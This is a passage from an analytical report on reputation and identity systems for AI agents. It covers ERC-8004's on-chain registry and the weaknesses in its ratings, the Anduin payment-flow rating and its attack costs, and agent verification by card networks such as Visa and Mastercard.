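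Trade in names may solve a problem seen on eBay and in the laboratory, where sellers behaved worse just before they left. Friedman and Resnick mention another model by Tadelis, in which sellers stay honest to the end because they can privately sell their names when they leave. In the example, a departing seller could steal 30 or sell its clean name for up to 30.25. However, Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies in which this trade did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

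The example also suggests that the market for names would fail if a thief could rob many buyers before the first complaint appeared. A thief who can steal only 30 will not pay 30.25 for a name, but one who can rob ten buyers will take 300 and can outbid every honest newcomer.

AI agents' identities are now easy to sell. The first draft of the registry standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), listed ownership through tokens only as a possible future direction. In the version now in use, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. According to Quicknode's guide, *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), the designers ruled out non-transferable tokens because owners may have legitimate reasons to hand over an agent, such as the sale of a business.

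The ratings stay with the token, so a buyer acquires the agent's whole history. The new owner can also change the name, the description and the list of services. But when the token is transferred, the registry erases the address the agent signs with, and the new owner has to authorise another. The blockchain also keeps a public record of the transfer. Customers can therefore notice the sale and give the older ratings less weight, which customers in Tadelis's model cannot do.

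An owner can make a sale harder to notice. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets an owner tie an agent's identity to a second token. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same, so a customer has to look up the second token to discover the sale. An owner could also privately hand over the secret key that controls the identity, and then no transfer would appear.

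A sale can include the agent's software as well as its name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a standard for tokens that carry encrypted data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the buyer keeps running the same model, the old ratings still indicate the quality of its work, but not the new owner's honesty.

An operator can also keep the identity and replace the model. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity tie together the operator, the model or software version, the payment authority, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Customers could then see a declared change of model, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

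Treating every upgraded agent as a newcomer would force an honest operator to do another 31 unpaid jobs each time, giving it a reason to delay or conceal improvements. Ignoring model changes would let a dishonest operator earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A reasonable compromise is to keep the operator's record of delivering work and paying refunds, but give less weight to ratings of the old model's quality. Customers would still need outside tests, like the fingerprint checks that exposed the resellers described in the first section, to catch operators who changed models without declaring it.

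## ERC-8004, an open registry of AI agents and their ratings

ERC-8004 stores AI agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains, where any buyer can read them and no firm can quietly delete them. It has no central company like eBay, which saw every sale and decided who could leave a rating. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, writes that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. Its identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, and copies now run on more than twenty blockchains.

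### One agent from registration to rating

An operator that wants to sell contract summaries, for example, can register an agent by calling a function on the identity registry. The function creates a numbered token, such as agent 4,205 on Base, a low-cost blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description of what it does, and the web addresses where other agents can reach it. Anyone can register any number of agents. The file is optional, and nobody checks it.

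The law firm's AI agent from the first section searches the registry for agents that summarise contracts, reads a few of their files and looks up their ratings. It contacts a seller, pays over x402 and receives the summaries. It can then rate the seller without having to register. A rating is a number with up to two tags for what it measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". The buyer can add a link to a longer review, which may include a reference to the payment. The buyer can withdraw the rating later, but the entry stays visible. Anybody can attach a reply to the rating.

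The reputation registry turns away only the accounts that own or manage the agent. An owner can get around this by opening another account.

The third registry, for validation, is meant for jobs where a customer's opinion cannot establish whether the work was done correctly. The seller asks a named validator to check a job, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job, putting up a stake that it loses if it reports falsely. Or it might check a certificate from secure hardware that shows which program ran, or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output. The certificate or the proof could expose a seller that charges for an expensive model but runs a cheap one.

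Buyers cannot yet use an official validation registry. Singh reports that developers withdrew it for rework, and as of September 2026 it was not among the official contracts. Some developers are building their own. One describes a validator on Ethereum's discussion forum, running on a test network, that gives anyone 24 hours to challenge a result and makes the loser of a dispute forfeit a deposit. That could suit an expensive job, but a buyer of five-cent summaries is unlikely to wait a day for each one.

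The standard has no rules for payments, for penalties on dishonest validators, or for turning ratings into an overall score. According to its text in Ethereum's archive, fake identities can still inflate an agent's reputation, and other people are expected to build services that assess the raters.

The first version of ERC-8004 required a seller to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and a later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100. A contributor to Ethereum's forum argued that authorisation discouraged honest feedback without stopping fake accounts. The version now in use has neither rule. Sellers can no longer choose who rates them, but someone who has never dealt with a seller can give it almost any score.

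### 173,000 agents, few of them in business

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. An earlier study, *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), covers only Ethereum, which has the fewest agents and ratings of the three.

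| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The second row comes to about 12,000 agents. It counts services listed in the registration files, so the number that worked may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a file, but about 49,000 shared the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

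An operator may leave an entry empty to reserve a number before launching an agent, so an empty entry is not necessarily a sign of fraud. Ratings for empty entries are harder to explain. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, reports similar results from a separate count on Ethereum. It found about 34,000 agents by 9 June 2026, 95% of which had no client on record. It also found few ratings of one agent by another, but it may have missed some because an AI agent can leave ratings from an ordinary account without registering. According to *AgentValve*, blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October, but that total is a poor guide to how many are in business.

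### Why the average rating cannot be trusted

Xiong and colleagues argued that a buyer could rely on an agent's average rating only if the ratings shared a common scale, resisted manipulation by a few raters, came from real transactions, and cost more to fake than a faker could gain. The registry's ratings met none of these conditions.

Some raters score out of 5 and others out of 100, even under the same tag, so an agent with a perfect score from one rater of each kind would average 52.5. Other raters use the number for something else, such as revenue, which accounted for 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base. The standard deliberately lets developers measure whatever they like, which is useful for storing information but makes an average across tags meaningless.

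The average is also easy to move. The registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so a single rating can set an average to anything. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 80, for a total of 320. To raise the average to 95, an attacker needs five ratings that total 475, so it submits a rating of 155. To reduce the average to zero, it submits −320. In general, if an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves the average to a target τ is

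(n + 1) × τ − n × m

A long record does not protect an agent, because an attacker can simply submit a larger negative rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help, but an attacker could still submit several. Raising the average from m to τ would then take

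n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. The agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. An agent with 400 would need 400 more, so here a long record does help. Few agents have one. The average rated agent had two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, five perfect scores or fewer were enough to lift between 68% and 88% of agents to 90, depending on the blockchain.

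Ruining a good agent's rating is easier than raising a mediocre one's. If an honest seller has 20 ratings that average 95, two ratings of zero lower the average to 86.4, and the seller then needs 38 perfect ratings to get back to 95. Each zero is 95 points below the original average and each perfect rating is only 5 points above it, so one zero cancels 19 perfect ratings. If buyers' agents refuse any seller below 90, the two zeros shut this seller out just as a false blacklist entry would. Posting both on Base would cost a competitor about half a cent.

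On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings referred to neither a payment nor a task, so almost none came with evidence that the rater was a customer. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a typical example from Base, in which the rater gives an agent 100 points for "privacy" and praises ERC-8004 itself as a well-designed standard, but doesn't mention any work that the agent did. Quicknode also shows a similar rating on Ethereum, in which the rater again mentions no work and gives 100 points with the comment that "audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments".

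Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the raters on Base had ever paid anyone by the usual x402 method. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid from a different account, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

The researchers compared the cost of a rating with the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. The true totals are probably higher, since the researchers left out payments that they could not assign to a single agent.

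This comparison suggests that manipulation is cheap, but it does not show that it is profitable. An attacker gains only if buyers choose sellers by their ratings, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether they do. The median agent earned 70 cents in about three months, so most of these agents were hardly worth attacking. The danger would grow if more money depended on the same averages.

### Raters with the same first source of money

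A new blockchain account needs some of that blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each rater and grouped raters with the same funder, including across blockchains. They treated raters in the same group as likely to be under common control and recalculated each agent's score without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
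|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Over the three blockchains, 28,425 of 34,461 rated agents would lose every rating they had.

Some of the groups look very much like the work of one operator. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 accounts that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of the ratings from these accounts were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine accounts with a common source left 90 ratings for three agents, and almost nine in ten were perfect scores.

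The method also misses some. It ignores money that arrives through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), because many unrelated people may use the same one. The researchers traced who had operated one such contract on Base and found 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then became inactive. A careful attacker could also evade the method by funding its accounts from different places.

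Honest raters can share a source of money too. An exchange may pay thousands of customers' withdrawals from one account, and a platform may give new users their first few cents to cover fees. Xiong and colleagues describe a platform, Nookplot, that registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. If Nookplot also paid those users' first fees, the method would treat them as one operator. The study reports no test of how many honest raters the method flags.

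The study's own figures give some reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings included a reference to a payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. For at least 600 of the flagged ratings, the reference led to a real payment, nearly always made through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a platform that holds buyers' money until a job is done. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment proves nothing, since nobody verifies it. They may be right, because an operator can pay itself or copy a reference to somebody else's payment. But the figures would look the same if one platform had supplied many real customers with their first funds.

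The flagged raters also may not always have been trying to promote someone. For agents that had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, as one would expect if they were false praise. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by a median of 9.1 points. The repeated ratings of 70 could have come from an automated scoring service or a test. Even so, a buyer who took the 20 accounts for 20 customers would be badly misled.

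The largest groups are convincing evidence that a few parties wrote most of the ratings, but the 90.6% figure for Base is much weaker evidence of how many raters were dishonest. An honest seller's ratings could all be flagged because its customers came through one platform. A buyer that discards every flagged rating would then offer that seller a newcomer's terms, however much good work it had done.

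### Leaving the filtering to buyers

A buyer who wants a summary of ratings from the ERC-8004 registry has to list the raters to include. The standard's designers did not intend buyers to average every rating. Singh adds that early participants opposed a single official score because it would invite gaming and could give one scoring service a monopoly. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a use of the data that the standard advises against.

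The defence is fair, but it does not help the law firm's agent much. The agent still has to decide which of 3,073 unknown raters to trust before it can choose among unknown sellers. A service could do this for it. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's averages and calculates its own score for agents on Base. However, Xiong and colleagues write that the general system for judging raters, which the designers expected others to build, does not exist yet. A buyer that uses a service like Helixa is also trusting a company again, as eBay's customers did, but it can at least change companies without losing the ratings, because they remain public.

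Judging raters by their history also reduces their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can list all the ratings a client has given an agent, and could work out a firm's trading patterns from them. A firm that wants to hide its suppliers from competitors has a reason to rate from a new account each time, but a sensible filter would ignore those accounts because they have no history.

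Filtering also can't recover a bad record on another blockchain. Each blockchain keeps its own ratings, so an agent that cheats on Base can start again on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both Base and BNB Smart Chain, and found almost no correlation between the two scores. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes combining an agent's records into one score, with penalties that persist. But it combines only the records that the agent has linked, so an agent that cheated could leave out its bad record.

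### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version of the standard include a single test of whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide the placeholders. They also recommend a fixed unit and range for each tag, and one standard tag for an overall rating. The registry would then reject a score of −155,000, and nobody would average ratings on different scales, such as 5 out of 5 and 100 out of 100.

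One proposed repair is to replace the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out extreme scores, and to limit how much any one rater can contribute. One account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median is much harder to move when an agent has many ratings, but if the agent has only four, an attacker with five accounts controls the result. Five ratings on Base cost less than a cent and a half, so the repair works only if extra accounts also become harder to use.

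One way to do so is to require every rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would protect honest sellers from sabotage better than it would protect buyers from false praise. An attacker would have to buy a five-cent summary from a rival before giving it a zero. That would make the zero about twenty times as expensive, and most of the money would go to the victim. False praise would stay cheap, because an agent's operator would be paying itself. The registry would also have to check that the payment went from the rater to the agent, which is impossible at present when the money passes through a shared account.

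Another proposal is to make a rating cost more when it has more influence. A rater might deposit a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating, or ratings might count in proportion to the money the rater has spent. Stakes would discourage some honest complaints, since a buyer who has lost five cents has little reason to risk more to warn others.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues would limit the influence of each source of funds or verified identity, rather than each account. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account that shares the owner's source of funds. A limit is gentler than deleting flagged ratings, because a group of honest customers would keep some influence. But if the registry counted everyone who had withdrawn money from one large exchange as a single rater, thousands of customers might have no more influence than one. Using verified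 identities would avoid that mistake, but users would lose the anonymity that draws some of them to an open registry.

*AgentValve* instead lets a buyer pay a seller only as much as a chain of existing trust between them allows, so a crowd of fake accounts that praise one another cannot raise the limit. Approving a common payment this way costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for a five-cent summary but could be worthwhile for a job that costs hundreds of dollars.

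## Anduin, a rating computed from AI agents' payments

An attacker can open new accounts for almost nothing, which is a problem for most of the proposed repairs to ERC-8004. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave this kind of attack its name, explains why an open network has trouble telling whether many identities belong to different participants or to the same one.

Without a trusted authority to check identities, a network can only set newcomers a task that nobody could do for two names at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the slowest machine. If that machine is a phone, an attacker with a computer a thousand times as fast can pass as a thousand participants. The network also has to test everybody at the same moment, or one machine can solve puzzles for one name after another. Letting established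 members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If five members must vouch, an attacker who gets five names past the puzzle can admit as many more as they want. Douceur concluded that no large open system could meet the conditions needed for such tests to keep out false identities.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no reputation score can make false identities useless if it treats all accounts alike and depends only on the pattern of dealings among them. An attacker can copy the entire network, with a fake account for each real one and a fake payment for each real payment. The copy of the best-rated seller then gets the same score as the original.

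A score measured from a chosen starting point can resist this. If the law firm's AI agent trusts only sellers it can reach through a chain of dealings that begins with its own, a copied network doesn't help the attacker until something connects it to the real one. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on such chains are safe.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, had already described a way to give each member of a file-sharing network one trust score based on its history of uploads. Praise from members with high scores counted for more. To stop fake members from raising one another's scores in a circle, the calculation repeatedly returned some weight to a few members that the network's designers trusted from the start. All members saw the same scores, so they all depended on the designers' choice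 of those few.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed something similar for x402. Their method starts with buyers who have a good reputation elsewhere, for example as successful traders, and passes that reputation on to the sellers they pay. A seller with no outside reputation gets a score proportional to the weighted average of its customers' scores, so 10,000 new accounts with no reputation add nothing. But new accounts can lower a seller's score by dragging down the average. If 50 equally reputable buyers had each just paid a seller $100, a competitor could halve that seller's score by sending it 333 payments of $1 from new accounts. Shi and Joo report no tests of the method.

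### Routes through shared providers

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from each buyer's own payments instead. They did the research at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most x402 payments, so Circle gains if these payment records turn out to be valuable.

Anduin needs no reviews and no change to x402. It treats each buyer and each provider (a seller of some service) as a point on a map, and draws a link wherever a buyer has paid a provider in a recent period, such as the last 90 days. The amount paid is the link's capacity. To advise a buyer, the system takes four steps:

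1. It lists the buyer's known providers, meaning those the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds co-users, the other buyers who have paid at least one of the same providers.
3. It lists the candidates, which are providers that co-users have paid and the buyer has not.
4. It rates each candidate by how much could flow to it from the buyer along these links.

Suppose the law firm's agent has paid a translation service $10. A co-user has paid the same service $4 and has paid a new summary service $6. The route runs from the law firm's agent to the translation service, from there to the co-user, and on to the summary service. It can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so it carries $4. In general, a route from buyer b through known provider p and co-user c to candidate q carries

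min(w(b, p), w(c, p), w(c, q))

where w is the amount that the buyer in each pair has paid the provider. No money moves along the route. The $4 is a measure of how strongly the buyer's own purchases connect it to the candidate.

With several co-users, the routes may share links. Say a second co-user has paid the translation service $15 and the summary service $12. Anduin has three ways to combine the two routes:

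- The maximum-flow rating is the most that all the links can carry together. Everything has to pass through the law firm's own $10 link, so the rating is 10.
- The summed rating gives each co-user a separate copy of that link. The first co-user contributes 4 and the second contributes 10, for a rating of 14.
- The amplified rating also makes one copy for each co-user but lets them share the copies. The link can now carry 20, the second co-user can contribute the full 12, and the rating is 16.

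In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove had already applied maximum flow to past successful sales on online marketplaces, to check whether the flow between a buyer and a seller was large enough to cover a proposed purchase. Ramji and colleagues wanted to rank hundreds of candidates, and maximum flow is bad at that because many candidates reach the buyer's own limit and tie.

### What fake customers have to spend

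An attacker who wants to promote its own summary service can open a thousand accounts and have each of them pay it $1,000. The attacker gets this money back, so it loses only the transaction fees. But the accounts count as co-users only if they have paid the translation service, and no route can carry more than its account has paid that service. To get a rating of 4, the attacker has to pay $4 to honest providers that the law firm's agent already uses, whether from one account or a thousand. Ramji and colleagues prove that this limit holds for all three ratings.

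Money makes a better test than puzzles here because a computer can solve one puzzle after another, but an agent that pays $4 to somebody else can't spend that $4 again.

The attacker receives translations from the service it pays, although the proof treats the payment as a pure loss. An operator that needs translations anyway pays nothing extra for its influence. The same payment also gives it influence with every buyer who uses that service. An attacker would therefore look for popular providers and buy things it can use or resell.

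### Tests on 66 million payments

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 16 blockchains, covering 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent, and involved 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers.

The test compared ratings calculated from the 90 days up to 21 June with the first new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Of the 136,646 buyers in the first period, only 3,656 paid anybody in the second, and the test could use only the 813 of those who tried a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid. The lists of candidates averaged 381 names, so a random guess would put the provider the buyer chose first about 0.3% of the time.

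To measure the cost of manipulation, the researchers added an imaginary provider and calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to move it up the lists of all 813 buyers. The table compares Anduin's ratings with three simpler rules.

| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Next provider ranked above a random candidate | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
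| Payments received | 3.7% | 81% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount spent by co-users | 12.1% | 75% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | 88% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | 76% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | 87% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | 87% | $8,259 | $554 |

Counting co-users predicts the next provider as well as Anduin does, since the gap between 23.2% and 22.8% is about three buyers. But faking first place costs 23 times as much under Anduin. (Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% for the amplified rating, but that result uses a different way of weighting payments, and they don't give the cost of faking first place under it.) Maximum flow did badly because it produced ties for 78% of buyers. Counting payments looks safe only at the very top of the ranking, where an attacker would need 12.8 million payments to overtake the busiest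 provider.

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, or about $10 a buyer. That is a real obstacle to a seller of five-cent answers, but less of one to a seller who hopes to steal $30 orders like the law firm's. Targeting a single buyer costs even less relative to what that buyer spends. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291.

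These costs also depend on who pays the transaction fees. The figures in the table assume that the attacker pays a fee of 1.7 cents on each payment and that this amount is added to the payment's weight in the ratings. But Ling and colleagues, who studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, found that facilitators pay the fees there, at about a quarter of a cent each. An attacker who bought 1,000 answers from a known provider at a tenth of a cent each would then spend $1 and gain $18 of weight. Weighting payments by their dollar value alone removes this advantage and hardly affects accuracy, since the amplified rating still puts the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

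### When a known provider is dishonest

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. That is a strong assumption in a market where buyers try services for a cent. An attacker could run a good, cheap translation service, wait for the law firm's agent to spend $1 there, and then use it to promote a fraudulent summary service.

A thousand fake accounts each pay $1 to the translation service and $1 to the summary service. The attacker gets all of this money back and spends only the 2,000 fees, or $34 at the researchers' rate. The fraud gains little under the maximum-flow rating, because the law firm's own link carries only $1. The summed and amplified ratings count that link once for every co-user, so both give the summary service a rating of 1,000. The amplified rating did best of the three in the tests, but it is one of the two that fail badly when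 this assumption is wrong.

Some of the payments in the tests may also have come from operators trading with themselves, since most of the payments Ling and colleagues studied on Base were self-payments or stayed within groups of linked accounts. One operator gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each. Those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded them. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of the $44.1 million total to services in the main public catalogue whose customers had no visible link to them. Independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, since many honest sellers are not in the catalogue.

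Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments, but they describe no filter for groups of linked accounts. A group that deals only with itself does little damage to outsiders' ratings, because honest buyers have no route into it, but it could distort the accuracy figures. If an operator's accounts all visit its own services in the same order, the next provider is easy to predict for reasons unrelated to trust.

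### Paying is not the same as being satisfied

A seller that takes five cents over x402 and delivers nothing gains a link on Anduin's map of payments, just as an honest seller does. In the tests, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once. Some of those buyers needed only one answer, and others may have regretted the purchase.

Repeat business is better evidence. Ramji and colleagues got their best result by counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, which put the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. This count is also hard to fake, since an AI agent can make hundreds of payments in a few seconds but has to wait a month to pay on 30 different days. They left this version out of the main comparison because they could not put a price on the waiting.

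Buyers who can't tell a cheap model's summaries from an expensive one's will keep returning to a seller that uses the cheap model, and each payment will make that seller look better. The tests would not reveal this, because they measure whether Anduin can predict whom a buyer will pay next, not how good the service is.

Anduin is weak as a joint sanction because it has no way to record a complaint. If customers catch a seller cheating and leave, the seller's rating falls only as their old payments drop out of the 90-day period. However, this also protects honest sellers from false complaints. On ERC-8004, a competitor can shut out a good seller with two false ratings that cost half a cent. In Anduin, extra payments can never lower a seller's rating, so a competitor can only push the seller down the list by paying honest providers enough to raise them above it.

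### Buyers and sellers without connections

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, because that buyer has no known providers. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved services, which again requires a trusted authority. After one purchase, Anduin can produce some ratings for the buyer.

New sellers have a harder time because they stay unrated until a co-user tries them. An honest newcomer could get a rating the way an attacker does, by buying from popular providers and then paying itself. The cost of an attack, as Ramji and colleagues call it, would then serve as an entry fee. This is another form of the penalty on newcomers that becomes necessary when agents can easily take new names.

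Even established traders may lack connections. Ling and colleagues compared the customers of the 40 largest recipients on Base and found that the typical pair had none in common. Without shared customers, there are no routes. For about 9% of the 813 buyers in Anduin's tests, the candidate list did not include the provider they chose next. The share would probably be higher among all buyers, since these 813 were unusual in coming back and trying a new provider.

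### Limiting the money at risk

A buyer cannot tell from a high rating how much it can safely pay. *AgentValve*, the scheme from the previous section that ties payments to chains of trust, sets that amount by giving each link in its network a dollar limit. If honest agents have two links to a dishonest operator's accounts, each with a limit of $10, at most $20 of their money is at risk at any moment, however many accounts the operator opens. In simulations with 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk did not grow under AgentValve, but it grew 10,000-fold under a score that added up everyone's feedback.

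A $5 payment sets aside $5 of the limit on every link along its route. If the buyer is satisfied, each link regains its $5 and the buyer gains a direct $5 link to the seller. If the buyer complains, the limit on every link along the route permanently falls by $5. The agents in between therefore lose some of their power to recommend, much as a diamond dealer was held responsible for the visitor he brought into the trading hall. A new seller can get its first $5 of trust by paying a non-refundable $5 fee, so if it steals the first $5, it only recovers what it paid.

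Complaints bring back the risk of sabotage, because a malicious buyer can purchase from honest sellers and complain each time to destroy the links it used. *AgentValve* limits the damage by capping the length of routes. With a cap of six links, each dollar the saboteur has paid to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust between them.

The protocol also turns away a lot of honest trade. Its designers built a network of 1,055 agents from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. In 44 cases, the network's links could not have carried the payment by any route, and only 50 payments went through even under the most generous settings tested. The other sellers were shut out because too little trust connected them to the buyer, although nobody had accused them of anything. Nearly all payments went through in a denser simulated network, so the problem should shrink if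 the market grows.

The $20 limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If a buyer reports that it is satisfied because it didn't notice that its summaries came from a cheap model, the seller's limit goes up. If the buyer reports nothing, the links recover after a deadline and the seller can cheat again.

### Separate records for separate tasks

The payment records behind Anduin include who paid whom and how much, but not what the payment was for. A co-user's long history with a weather service therefore counts towards that service's rating even if the buyer is looking for a service to summarise contracts. Shi and Joo partly address this by combining their score with a search of sellers' descriptions, but sellers choose what to write in them.

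*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind of work, with a note of how thoroughly the results were checked. In its example, one agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 such jobs and 30 security audits, 85% of them successful according to human experts. If a client needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million, a single score would favour the first agent, but separate records would favour the second because of its audit experience. Even if the first agent had successfully completed ten audits, they would count for less if only an automated scanner had checked them. The client could still hire that agent but demand a larger stake.

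This comes closer than Anduin to what a buyer wants to know, because it records whether the work was good. But it needs much more information, and Chishti and colleagues have not tested it. They leave open how to measure the strength of a check, what to do when experts disagree, and how to stop agents and checkers from colluding. An agent that moves into a new kind of work would also start again as a newcomer, however well it had behaved elsewhere. An expert's review is clearly worth paying for on a $10 million program, but it would cost far more than a five-cent summary, so the records for cheap jobs would consist almost entirely of automated checks.

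## Identity checks for shopping agents by card networks and websites

Card networks and some large websites admit an AI agent only if it can prove who runs it and, when it pays, what its customer has allowed it to spend. The payments industry calls this "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on people. Open registries like ERC-8004, by contrast, let anyone enter an agent.

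The checks mostly concern agents that buy. An online shop wants to tell a customer's agent from a bot testing stolen card numbers, and to be sure the customer won't disown the order later. According to Visa figures cited by VentureBeat, the company prevented $40 billion in fraud in the year to September 2023, much of it attempted by bots that tried combinations of card numbers until one worked.

### One pair of shoes

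Visa explains its system with a cardholder named Julie, who wants her AI agent to buy her some shoes.

The company behind the agent has to register first. Visa asks for its legal name, website, city and country. It also asks for either a business number, such as a tax ID, or details of the company's relationship with a bank that handles card payments for merchants. The company also joins the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check the agent's signature. The company starts with test data, then moves to certification and finally to live payments, and needs Visa's approval for each move.

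Julie then adds her card. According to Visa, her bank confirms her identity and she creates a passkey, a login secret tied to her device. The agent receives a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use.

When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its requests with a private key. To check the signature, the shop uses details from the request to rebuild the text that the agent should have signed, then tests the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The signed details include the time, the shop's web address and whether the agent is browsing or paying, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). A thief who copies the signature therefore can't use it at another shop or again later.

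Suppose Julie picks a pair for $80 and approves the purchase with her passkey. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for that amount at that shop. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with what Julie approved. When the shop asks for the money, Visa compares the shop's request with the agent's. If the agent tries to spend $120 or pay a different shop, the payment should fail.

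In PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop*, a Visa executive named Torre imagines a customer whose AI agent buys sneakers that arrive far too big and in the wrong colours. Visa's records can help show who is at fault, because they contain the customer's instruction and the result of the purchase. If the customer approved a size 6 and the agent ordered a 9, the agent is at fault. If the agent ordered a 6 but a 9 arrived, the shop is at fault. The records help much less if the customer only asked for "something comfortable".

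A shop that checks every signature may still have to pay for fraud. According to *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Shaping Tomorrow, purchases by agents count by default as ordinary online card payments, and liability stays with the merchant.

### What was running in late 2026

Visa announced its protocol in October 2025. A year later, the company had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hobart-Williams reported the same week in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) that purchases were still few. On 18 November, Visa began a programme in Asia and the Pacific in which more than 50 payment companies and merchants test how to identify a trustworthy agent (FinWave Japan, *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*,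 2026).

Mastercard has a similar system, Agent Pay, which uses tokens for agents, passkeys and a record that auditors can follow. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents Verifiable Intent as a way to know that an agent did what its customer asked and nothing more.

Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ network of digital wallets, certifies what each agent may do and gives it a trust rating. The rating determines how much the agent can do on its own, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. Ant's protocol can also handle payments as small as a millionth of a dollar between agents, so it could in principle carry the five-cent purchases that now go over x402. Visa announced at the launch that it is working with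 Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402.

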